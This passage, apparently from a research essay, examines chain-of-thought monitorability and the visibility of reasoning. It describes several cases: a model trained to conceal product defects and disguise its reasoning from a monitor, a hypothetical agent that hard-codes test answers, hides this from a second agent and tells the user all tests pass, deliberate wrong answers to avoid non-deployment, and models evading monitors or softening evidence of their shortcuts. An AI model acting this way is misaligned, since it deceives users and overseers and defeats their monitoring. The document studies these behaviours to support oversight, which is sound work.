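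The same experiments show that leaving reasoning untrained may not protect it. In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the models were rewarded only for the task. The models wrote what looked like honest reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole. On Emmons and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4, reasoning from the coding model trained only on the task scored 4 for legibility but 0.81 for coverage, meaning that it was easy to read but left out most of what a reader needed. Coverage rose to 1.67 when the reward included the monitor and to 2.60 when it also included the bonus.

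Anwar and colleagues also built a harder test, in which honest reasoning could not get every reward. The model had to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044 while convincing the monitor that its answer would be wrong. They trained a small model with the bonus five times. In one run it stopped trying to fool the monitor. In three it partly succeeded, sometimes by writing mistakes into its reasoning and ignoring them when it answered. In the remaining run it wrote in a way the monitor couldn't follow, but its accuracy collapsed. The bonus cannot prevent such unreadable reasoning because it depends on how predictable the reasoning makes the output to the model itself, so a code that only the model understands still gets a high bonus.

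### A narrower rule

The results refute the claim that all training on reasoning damages it, but they don't show that penalising bad thoughts is safe. When the researchers used the monitor's reward without the bonus, the reasoning became more misleading in all three loophole tasks. Their main comparison has no run with the bonus but without the monitor. In their later paper, Anwar and colleagues removed the monitor from training. They say training for monitorability can "extend" the practice of protecting reasoning from direct pressure, which is a more modest claim than saying it can replace that practice. They also note that earlier attempts to reward reasoning for making a monitor more accurate brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

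The later paper includes a case that a ban on scoring reasoning would not have prevented. The team reproduced an experiment in which gpt-oss-120b was trained on synthetic documents and played a customer-support agent. Some documents taught it to conceal product defects, and others described a monitor that would read its reasoning and a threat to shut it down if the monitor detected concealment. The model learned to disguise its reasoning, even though the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning and no reward was applied to the chain of thought. It denied a defect in 55.6% of the attempts where there was one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After training to make its reasoning more informative, the model denied defects in 24.5% of attempts, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

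That is a good reason to allow repairs. But researchers had deliberately damaged this model, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. They also have not tested whether the improvement survives further training or new pressure to evade a monitor.

A narrower rule could forbid rewards that depend on whether the reasoning states a bad intention, but allow training that makes the reasoning more informative about the output. This rule would be harder to enforce than a complete ban. An outsider can ask a company whether it scored the reasoning at all, but would need much more detail to judge what a particular score encouraged. A company could describe a reward for clean, reassuring prose as a reward for clarity. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has proposed testing the results of training instead of banning methods, which would avoid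 the need to classify each reward.

### Where reasoning ends and communication begins

Any rule on training reasoning has to define what counts as reasoning. That was easy when a model wrote one chain of thought followed by one answer. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which he says blurs "the boundary we aim to preserve".

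Suppose an agent has to repair the median function and hand the work to a second agent, which will write the release notes. The first agent thinks in a private chain of thought and keeps a file of notes, which it rereads when the job gets too long for its context window. In the file it writes, "Even-length case still fails. Return the expected answers for the three test lists." It tells the second agent not to mention the lookup table, and tells the user that all tests pass.

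The developer clearly has to supervise the message to the user, because it is misleading, and the message to the second agent, because asking another agent to hide a shortcut is itself misconduct. The notes are harder to classify. The agent wrote them with a tool call, and developers can't leave tool calls unsupervised when the same tools can delete files or attack a server. But the agent wrote the notes for itself and uses them to continue its work, as it would a chain of thought.

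Penalising the plan in the notes risks losing the evidence, as it would with a chain of thought. But if the developer exempts the notes, the agent has an unsupervised place to leave instructions for the second agent, which may be able to open the same file. When grading the notes, the developer may not know whether another agent will read them later. That possibility isn't remote, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files.

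Even when the boundary between reasoning and messages is clear, supervising the messages can affect the reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this effect, which Drori and colleagues demonstrated with final answers, "feedback spillover". It can happen at many more points when an agent alternates between thinking and sending messages, because the developer may grade the text that follows each stretch of reasoning.

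Developers can reduce the effect by applying a penalty for a message only to the tokens of that message. Anwar and colleagues used this method in their repair experiments, applying one training signal only to the reasoning and another only to the output. The method doesn't stop changes that arise because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output. It also needs a reliable marker of where the reasoning ends. In Anwar and colleagues' equation task, models sometimes ignored the required markers and put reasoning outside them, which helped to fool the monitor. The team left those runs out of its results.

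Defenders of the rule can answer that even if the boundary is unclear, much of what an agent writes is clearly reasoning. An agent may write thousands of tokens that no tool executes and nobody else receives, and a developer can leave those untrained. The developer could treat everything else as communication, including the agent's notes to itself, and accept that the notes will become less candid. The more work agents do in files and messages, the more evidence this approach gives up. Pachocki says OpenAI has tried to keep to its rule of not supervising reasoning, and he does not think the problems are necessarily insurmountable. He hopes that a better understanding of how training objectives interact will help, as will monitors with access to the network's internal activity.

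### The costs of leaving reasoning alone

A complete ban would also rule out rewards for shorter reasoning, which save computing time and money. Anwar and colleagues tested whether a developer could keep most of these savings while recovering some of the monitorability lost by shortening the reasoning. After training gpt-oss-120b to write less, they trained it to make its reasoning more informative. On hard science questions, this recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the savings in length. On AIME problems, it recovered only 23.6% and kept 72.5%. A company might reasonably accept that trade-off for routine work but not for an agent with access to critical systems, and a complete ban would rule it out in both cases.

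Process supervision can also improve the reasoning steps, as it did in Uesato and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. For a tutoring program that shows pupils its working, better steps may matter more than leaving the reasoning untrained.

Harmful and private text also stays in reasoning that is left untrained. A model might work through part of the synthesis of a nerve agent before refusing to help. An AI agent that sorts a clinic's email might copy a patient's diagnosis into its reasoning, and the diagnosis could remain in the company's logs even if no reply mentions it. Penalizing such text in training could make both problems less common, and DeepSeek's safety reward for R1 covered the reasoning as well as the answer.

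A company can instead redact the reasoning after the model has written it, delete old logs or restrict who can read them. None of this puts training pressure on the model, but an investigator may later need a passage that the company has deleted. These measures also work only while the company controls the text, so the developer of an open-weight model can't filter what people see when they run it themselves.

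## Showing reasoning to users: the arguments and the record since 2024

A company that hides its models' reasoning from users has less need to train out offensive or private passages, but it takes the text away from people who were using it. OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its commercial models from the start. Anthropic and Google showed theirs for a while, then both began replacing it with summaries in the same week of May 2025.

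### What people used raw reasoning for

Much of the evidence comes from people who had just lost access to the reasoning. On 20 May 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries in AI Studio, its website where developers try out models. A user called Ji_LingXuan started a protest thread, *Massive Regression* (2025), on Google's developer forum. Many commenters there said they had used the reasoning to check how the model understood their requests. For example, if someone asks for a list of customers by region and the model starts its reasoning by deciding which regions to leave out, they can see the mistake and reword the prompt. Without the reasoning, they must guess why the answer is wrong. One commenter complained that this guessing led to repeated attempts, which used more tokens than before.

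Several commenters also found the reasoning more candid than the answers. One described a typical case in which the model notes that the user is wrong, then decides to stay positive and praise the idea. Someone who read the reasoning would learn about the mistake. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) says that the company's safety researchers had looked for similar contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers, and that these had helped them identify possible deception.

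The people who posted in the thread were annoyed and self-selected, and nobody measured how much longer their work took without the reasoning. But they described specific tasks, and Google accepted that developers had a good case.

Losing the reasoning matters more with agents, which may edit files or send messages many times before anyone sees a final answer. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders, and that customers should be able to see it because they pay for those tokens. An agent tidying a database might write, several steps ahead, that it plans to delete an old table. A customer who sees only the agent's actions would not learn of the plan until the agent issued the command. Software that holds dangerous commands for approval could also catch the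 deletion, but only if someone had listed that command as dangerous.

An anonymous developer described a hypothetical attack in a June 2026 Hacker News thread started by 0o_MrPatrick_o0. An attacker could plant instructions in a document that make the model send private data out through a tool, and the reasoning summary might not mention it. Customers can log calls to tools that run on their own machines, so they would be most exposed when the tools run on the provider's servers.

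Visible reasoning also lets outsiders study a model without the company's permission. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, points out that only the developer can examine a closed model's internal activity. The reasoning is one of the few other sources of evidence about how the model works. Yan and Hewitt, Zaman and Srivastava, and Anwar and colleagues needed no permission for their experiments because they used open-weight models. METR's investigators could read the raw reasoning behind the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access.

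Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that users learn much from raw reasoning. He told VentureBeat in 2025 that most people can't make sense of it, and that R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He and his co-authors argue that reasoning can look like the steps a person would write down without serving the same purpose. In several experiments, models trained on false reasoning paired with correct answers learned to solve problems about as well as models trained on carefully chosen reasoning.

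This is a good reason not to treat the reasoning as a justification for, say, medical advice. It is a weaker objection to using the reasoning for debugging, because a developer can test what the text suggests. If the model seems to have misread a sentence in the prompt, the developer can rewrite that sentence and see whether the answer improves. If it does, the reasoning was useful even if it left other things out.

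### The case for hiding it

Rivals can use a model's reasoning for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs or reasoning. Raw reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains intermediate steps that the answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) makes a safety argument as well as a commercial one. A model trained on another's harmless coding help may learn skills that also work for cyberattacks, without inheriting the safeguards against helping attackers.

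OpenAI tested how much protection it gets from hiding a model's exact reasoning. It trained two versions of the same student model on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One learned from the exact reasoning, and the other from the answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the first stage of training. After further training, it was ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and with less computing power, the other student did better.

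OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the spread of attack skills. Its results only partly support this, because a rival with the resources for the second stage of training may do just as well with summaries. The study was internal and covered one area of work, but its mixed result is more believable because OpenAI had an interest in finding a large effect.

Developers say that rivals try hard to get the hidden text. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (2026) describes an attempt in July 2026 involving 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also accuses Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Moonshot has denied developing its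 models through distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that the latest allegations, against Moonshot and DeepSeek, rest largely on anonymous sources and statements from American providers, and that no independent party has published records to confirm them.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't prevent distillation from ordinary output. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, another Chinese company, which it says was targeting Claude's coding and tool-use skills. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused DeepSeek of "inappropriately" distilling OpenAI's models to train R1, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. OpenAI was already hiding o1's raw reasoning by then, so if Altman is right, hiding it didn't prevent distillation. In 2026, independent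 researchers also found that they could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though Tom's Hardware reports that their attacks stopped working after the companies responded.

Still, a company that showed its raw reasoning while its rivals hid theirs would probably attract more copying. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said that Chinese developers turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences in 2026. If they are right, when one company hides its reasoning, the others risk more copying by showing theirs.

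Users can also misuse the reasoning directly. Anthropic warned that they might study it to find better ways around Claude's safeguards, and that it might contain dangerous material even when the final answer was harmless. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company encrypted any dangerous part of the reasoning, which it expected to do rarely, and told the user that the rest was unavailable. Encryption is much less useful against people looking for ways around the safeguards, because an ordinary passage can show how the model decides what to refuse.

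Hiding the reasoning because it is long and confusing is harder to justify. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, said that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app. Google could have put it behind a button in the app and left it available to developers.

OpenAI also argues that hiding the reasoning protects its value for safety, because it spares the company public pressure to clean up the text. Evidence that showing reasoning leads companies to train it is limited. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning and trained it with a safety reward, as OpenAI's argument would predict, but DeepSeek may have had other reasons for the reward. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning without giving it the character training that shapes Claude's usual tone, and warned users that the text would sound detached and would sometimes be wrong. The people protesting on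 Google's forum wanted the unpolished text back.

Those users were mostly developers, though, and Anthropic soon began moving to summaries. Neither case shows what a company would do if newspapers printed a shocking passage from its most popular model's reasoning.

Anthropic had a related worry, which it called much more speculative, that a model might start to hide some of its thoughts if it learned during training that people would see its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues' customer-support model did something similar after training on documents about a monitor that would read its reasoning, so the idea is at least plausible. But hiding the reasoning to avoid these problems also makes it harder for outsiders to check that a company has left it untrained.

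### OpenAI's reasons in 2024 and 2026

When OpenAI launched o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it hid the model's raw chain of thought from users. It said it had weighed several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought, but didn't say which mattered most. It also said it did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought directly, meaning one it had not trained to follow its policies. OpenAI admitted that hiding the text had disadvantages, and tried to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answers.

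Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024). He thought OpenAI had two key reasons for hiding the reasoning. It wanted the model to reason about its safety rules without showing users text that might break them, and it wanted to stop other companies from training on the reasoning, which is what he took "competitive advantage" to mean.

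In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hidden o1-preview's reasoning to protect it from supervision pressure in the long term. In a footnote, he called preventing distillation "a secondary reason" and said that keeping the reasoning monitorable had been the bigger priority throughout development. He did not mention user experience.

The two accounts are compatible. The 2024 announcement said that monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts in unaltered form, so Pachocki didn't invent the motive later. But the announcement didn't rank the reasons, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the company ranked them this way at the time.

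OpenAI's more recent work on protecting the reasoning is easier to explain as a defence against distillation. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that automated attacks had recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* (2026) adds that the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week over unauthorised distillation. A few people who secretly extracted the text would create little public pressure to make it presentable, but they could use it to train a competing model.

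The gpt-oss models also suggest that copying matters a great deal to OpenAI. The company let anyone read their reasoning, even though an embarrassing passage could lead to complaints there too. It had less to lose from copying because it was already giving the models away. Pachocki's ranking could still be right, because OpenAI could accept some public pressure on a side project that it would not accept on its main models.

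### From o1-preview to Claude's hidden reasoning

At first, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a summary of o1's reasoning. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, developers who paid to connect their own software to the model through the API didn't get even a summary.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and showed its full reasoning to all users. The essay calls this hugely popular and says it put pressure on Western developers to do the same. On 24 February, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its raw reasoning visible. Anthropic said that visible reasoning would help people trust and check Claude's answers, that it was useful for safety research, and that it was often interesting to read. DeepSeek may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic did not give it as a reason.

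Anthropic called the visible reasoning a "research preview" and said it would weigh the pros and cons again for later models. It also suggested a compromise in which a model would hide its reasoning by default but answer truthfully when asked about it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and developers could read its raw reasoning in AI Studio until 20 May. Google had removed it from its API some time earlier. When users protested, a Google employee confirmed the change and asked why they needed the text. Some were offended that Google had asked only after removing it, and at least one cancelled a subscription.

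Replying in the *Massive Regression* thread, Kilpatrick accepted that some uses required raw reasoning. He said the change was "purely cosmetic" because Gemini still reasoned in full before another step produced the summary. He added that API customers had been getting no reasoning at all, so summaries were an improvement for them. He called bringing the raw text back to AI Studio "something we can explore", and could imagine raw reasoning becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems as they did more of their work in it. Google was still hiding Gemini's reasoning in July 2026, when the independent researchers tested it.

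Anthropic released its Claude 4 models on 22 May 2025, two days after Google's change. For these models, a smaller model summarised long stretches of reasoning. Anthropic said this would be necessary only about 5% of the time, and that users would otherwise see the full reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its complete reasoning, so customers lost access to the full reasoning only as they moved to newer models.

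Anthropic then reduced what customers could see in several steps. By October 2025, it was telling API customers that they would receive summaries of Claude 4's reasoning, with more detail in the first few lines. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview returned no reasoning text unless the customer asked for a summary. Claude Opus 4.7 has the same default. On 16 April, Willison's *llm-anthropic 0.25* (2026) added support for the model and an option to display its summaries. By late November, Anthropic was also warning that several of its newer models might refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning in the answer. This is more restrictive than the compromise it had suggested in February 2025.

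The newer protections can inconvenience customers who have no interest in copying the model. Anthropic's API sends the full reasoning back in encrypted form, and the customer returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. In September 2026, Anthropic said some accounts would get an error if they had changed earlier parts of the conversation. They could avoid the error by dropping the encrypted reasoning, but Claude would then continue without it. At least one person on Google's forum had described removing failed attempts from a conversation to keep the model on task. A Claude customer who does this may now have to drop some of the model's earlier reasoning.

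Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss or Alibaba's QwQ-32B, its developer can't take it back. VentureBeat expected some businesses to choose such models over stronger ones that hide their reasoning. A developer could still keep its next model closed, and a company that hosts an open model can hide the reasoning from its customers.

| Developer and model | Shown from | Withdrawn | How long it lasted | Stated reason for hiding | State in late 2026 |
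|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1-preview and later commercial models | Never shown | Does not apply | Does not apply | In 2024: user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. In 2026: mainly supervision pressure, then distillation | Users see summaries |
| DeepSeek, R1 | January 2025 | Not withdrawn | 22 months so far | None | Anyone can run the model and read its reasoning |
| Anthropic, Claude | 24 February 2025 | From 22 May 2025, at first only for long reasoning | About three months on the newest models | "Preventing misuse" | No raw reasoning; newer models give summaries only on request |
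| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio | March 2025 | 20 May 2025 | About eight weeks | Better experience in the Gemini app; no reason specific to AI Studio | Google was still hiding Gemini's reasoning in July 2026 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | August 2025 | Not withdrawn | 15 months so far | None | Anyone can run the models and read their reasoning |

### Which decisions were competitive

Of the three American companies, only OpenAI gave competition as a reason when it first hid its models' reasoning. It had never shown customers that text, so it wasn't withdrawing access.

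In Google's case, outsiders inferred the motive. A user in the protest thread suggested that Google wanted to stop competitors from training on Gemini's reasoning, and VentureBeat also described hidden reasoning as protection against rivals. Kilpatrick didn't mention distillation. His explanation about user experience applied to the Gemini app, and he said that the developers' case for raw reasoning in AI Studio made "perfect sense". That leaves the change in AI Studio unexplained, so preventing distillation is a reasonable guess. Kambhampati's explanation for OpenAI, which he called cynical, was that the company may have realised people would notice how incoherent the raw text was. Google could have had the same worry.

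Anthropic's motive in May 2025 is also uncertain. "Preventing misuse" could refer to distillation, attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, or both. Leaving about 95% of the reasoning processes in full seems odd if the company mainly wanted to stop copying. But the rest, which were the longest, probably came from the hardest problems and would have been among the most useful to a rival. Anthropic also told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team, which suggests that it cared who was reading it. Anthropic gives faster responses as the main benefit of its later decision to return no reasoning text by default.

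Anthropic's motive for its 2026 defences is much clearer. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods reduced the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Like OpenAI, Anthropic presents this as a safety measure, but it also protects the company's business, so outsiders can't tell from the stated reason how much each motive mattered. By the time Anthropic announced these defences, its newest models had been returning summaries instead of raw reasoning for well over a year.

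### What a summary leaves out

For some purposes, a summary is better than the raw text. In an example from Anthropic, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary names Euclid's algorithm, shows three divisions and gives the answer, 21, so a reader can check every line. Kambhampati compares this kind of summary to the explanation a teacher gives after solving a new problem with many false starts, presented in the way that students will find easiest to follow.

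A developer may need to see the failed attempts too. Suppose Claude had first read 462 as 426, noticed the mistake and begun again. A summary of only the successful attempt would be accurate and would serve a student just as well, but a developer whose software sometimes garbles numbers would miss a sign of the fault.

People in the *Massive Regression* thread described other losses. Some found the summaries too general to show much more than that the model was thinking. One user wrote that the reasoning often disappeared in conversations in languages such as Chinese. Others could no longer see when Gemini was repeating failed attempts, or check the token count on their bill. They also missed the passages in which the model disagreed with them, which they had valued as honest criticism. A summariser might reasonably omit those passages as a detail of how Gemini chose its tone.

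Omissions from a summary matter most to someone looking for misconduct. If an agent attacked Hugging Face, a summary of its work could be accurate about almost everything it did, yet omit the one sentence showing that the agent knew it was exceeding its authorisation.

Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the reasoning, but *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that outsiders have no tools to check how faithful such summaries are. A company could test its summaries by comparing how much misbehaviour the same monitor catches from the raw reasoning and from the summaries. Only the company has both texts for a closed model, but anyone could run the comparison on an open-weight model. Those results might not apply to a company that uses a different summariser.

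Anthropic also offers a feature, still in beta in November 2026, that shows short progress updates between an agent's actions. In one example, the agent reports that some login code never refreshes an expired token and says which file it is about to edit. Someone following the work may find these updates more useful than pages of raw reasoning. But they are messages to the user, so developers have the same reasons to supervise them as any other message. An agent that has learned to sound reliable might leave out a shortcut that it discussed openly in its reasoning.

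## Whether unpenalised reasoning is still informative

Leaving reasoning unpenalised is worthwhile only if the reasoning stays informative. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was much less useful to a monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Yet the company was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning in training. If that is right, a developer can follow the practice and still lose much of the ability to monitor a model through its reasoning.

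### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI described the main set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). In each test, a monitor reads a record of what a model did and answers one question about it, such as whether the model cheated. The researchers need to know the correct answer to mark the monitor's, but that is hard to establish when the question is why a model did something. They use three kinds of test to address this problem.

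An intervention test changes one thing in the prompt and compares the model's behaviour with and without the change. In one example, a model answers a cybersecurity question, and one version of the prompt warns that developers won't deploy the model if it turns out to have advanced knowledge of the subject. If the model gives more wrong answers with the warning, the warning must be the cause, and a monitor should be able to find signs of this in the reasoning. In one attempt the model wrote, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." In another it just gave a wrong answer, which may have been an honest mistake. A single attempt isn't enough to tell, so the researchers have to compare many attempts with and without the warning. They always tell the monitor that the warning was there, even when it wasn't, so that the monitor's instructions don't reveal which prompt the model saw.

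A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways. If a maths problem requires the Chinese remainder theorem and the model solves it, the monitor should be able to find the theorem in the reasoning. In an outcome-property test, the result shows what the model did. For example, if a model can pass a set of coding tests only by cheating, and it passes, the monitor should detect the cheating.

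The researchers score each test with

g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts. The monitor flags 80 of the cheats and clears 855 of the 900 honest attempts, so the score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Now suppose a second model cheats in 500 of 1,000 attempts, and the monitor flags 400 of those and clears 475 of the rest. The score is still 0.76. F1, a more common measure that combines the share of cheats caught with the share of flags that are correct, would rise from 0.71 to 0.86 just because the second model cheats more. A monitor that flags everything gets a g-mean² of 0, and one that guesses at random gets 0.25.

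The score also depends on the monitor used. Guan and colleagues mostly used GPT-5 Thinking, while OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol in its main tests of Astra, so scores from the two reports aren't directly comparable.

They also vary whether the monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or everything. The version with only actions and answers shows how much a developer could still detect if readable reasoning disappeared.

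### What length, training and model size do

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that in almost every setting, monitors did better when they saw only the reasoning than when they saw only the actions and answers. They generally did best when they saw all three. Most models were fairly easy to monitor, but there were gaps, including very low monitorability on a test of whether the reasoning shows that a model is trying to please the user.

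Guan and colleagues also tested three models from other companies whose full reasoning they could read: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. These models' reasoning tended to be less monitorable than that of OpenAI's models. However, the comparison left out every test that involved tools, and an OpenAI model did the monitoring. It provides little evidence about Anthropic's later models and none about Google's. The legibility and coverage scores that Emmons and colleagues published for Google DeepMind measure whether a reader can follow a correct answer, so they don't show how monitorable Google's models are.

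Monitorability generally improved as reasoning got longer, so the researchers tried to get more reasoning from a model after it had finished by asking a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything sketchy. The model reasons again before it replies, and the monitor reads the new reasoning too. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

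Monitorability rose in the early steps of two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. OpenAI noted that this was only two runs and that much larger ones might behave differently. In a separate experiment, the researchers deliberately put direct pressure on the reasoning, and their tests detected the damage, although a low score on these tests doesn't identify the cause.

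Larger models do more computation for each token, so they could do more of their thinking without writing it down. To study this, the researchers trained a family of models, varying the computing used in initial training by a factor of about 100. They then trained all the models on the same reinforcement learning tasks and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the smaller model was easier to monitor.

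The researchers call the downside of this choice a "monitorability tax". As an invented example, suppose a large model solves 70% of a company's tasks with 1,000 tokens of reasoning each. A smaller model costs a quarter as much per token, but needs 6,000 tokens to solve 69%. The company would pay one and a half times as much for slightly worse results, and its customers might wait longer, but the monitor would have six times as much text to read. OpenAI's evidence for the trade-off is fairly thin. It trained each size of model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. It also measured ability on maths, science and coding, the same subjects it used in training.

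Extra computing also improved monitors of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, more when they could read its reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a strong model with a weaker one.

### How well models can control their reasoning

These tests mostly measure what models reveal when nobody asks them to hide it. A model that could rewrite its reasoning at will might do well on the tests and still hide something when it mattered. Researchers therefore also measure how often a model can change its reasoning as instructed while still doing the task. This is called controllability, and a high score is a warning sign.

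In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities published a large study of whether models can control their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary test problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or to avoid a certain word. The models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word, remarked on the mistake, and then used it four more times.

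Accounts of the study give different figures for the highest score. OpenAI says no "current frontier model" exceeded 15.4%, and Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* repeats that figure. The Decoder gives a range from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both can be right if OpenAI did not count Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then a year old, as a current frontier model. The models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time, so they had far less control over their reasoning than over their answers.

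Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. Reinforcement learning cut one small open model's score by more than 90%. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said that nobody knew why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

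Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. All three scores come from the same test conditions, which differ from those behind the March range.

| Tester | Conditions | Share of reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Question answering, tool use and coding | 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models; up to 36.1% for all models, according to The Decoder |
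| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 system card, as reported by The Decoder | Reasoning 10,000 characters long | GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.3%; GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.2% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Three question-answering sets; reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-6 Astra 60.9%; GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%; GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7% |
| UK AI Security Institute, in OpenAI's system card | The institute's own evaluation | GPT-6 Astra 93%; GPT-5.6 Sol 48% |

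The table's 15.4% and 60.9% can't be compared directly because they were measured under different conditions. Short reasoning is easier to control, and 10,000 characters of English is about 2,500 tokens, at least twice as long as the reasoning behind Astra's score. But the change in conditions can't explain most of the increase, because GPT-5.5 Thinking scored only 1.7% under the same conditions as Astra. OpenAI also says that results on the question-answering sets closely track those on the full set of tasks. The UK institute got a much higher figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the exact score depends heavily on the test, but the institute also found a large increase from Sol to Astra.

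A model that can control how it writes its reasoning, for example by keeping it in lower case, won't necessarily be good at hiding a plan. Inc. Russia reports that in OpenAI's November 2026 study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, those with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in separate tests. The researchers therefore treat controllability as an indirect sign of risk. Astra was better than Sol at both controlling its reasoning and evading monitors, but that could be because it was generally more capable.

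### What Astra's reasoning stopped revealing

OpenAI used an updated version of Guan and colleagues' tests to compare Astra with Sol. A monitor given only the reasoning and a monitor given everything both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, but a monitor given only actions and answers did better on Astra.

Most of the loss came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was more often empty or nearly empty, and it tended to leave out or soften the evidence that a monitor needed. At the medium setting for reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length, the difference between the models mostly disappeared on three tests, including one in which the model has to cheat to pass and another in which it carries out a secret side task. This fits the earlier finding about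 length and suggests that a developer could recover some monitorability by making Astra reason for longer, though this would take more compute.

On two other tests, one covering destructive actions and the other health questions, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. The health prompts included a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the opinion. This resembles the planted-hint experiments on older models. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, an improvement that a developer who read only the reasoning would have missed.

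Astra also used milder words for its shortcuts. On the impossible coding tasks, it often presented a workaround as a normal way to divide up code, while Sol more openly described getting around a restriction. OpenAI says the change is consistent with more motivated reasoning, in which a model argues towards what it was going to do anyway, but doesn't consider it clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

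The better results from actions alone are only partly good news. On some tests, Astra's answers were more open about what had influenced them. But on the test with a secret side task, the score rose because Astra hid its violation less skilfully than Sol did, and OpenAI did not find that Astra was less intent on hiding it.

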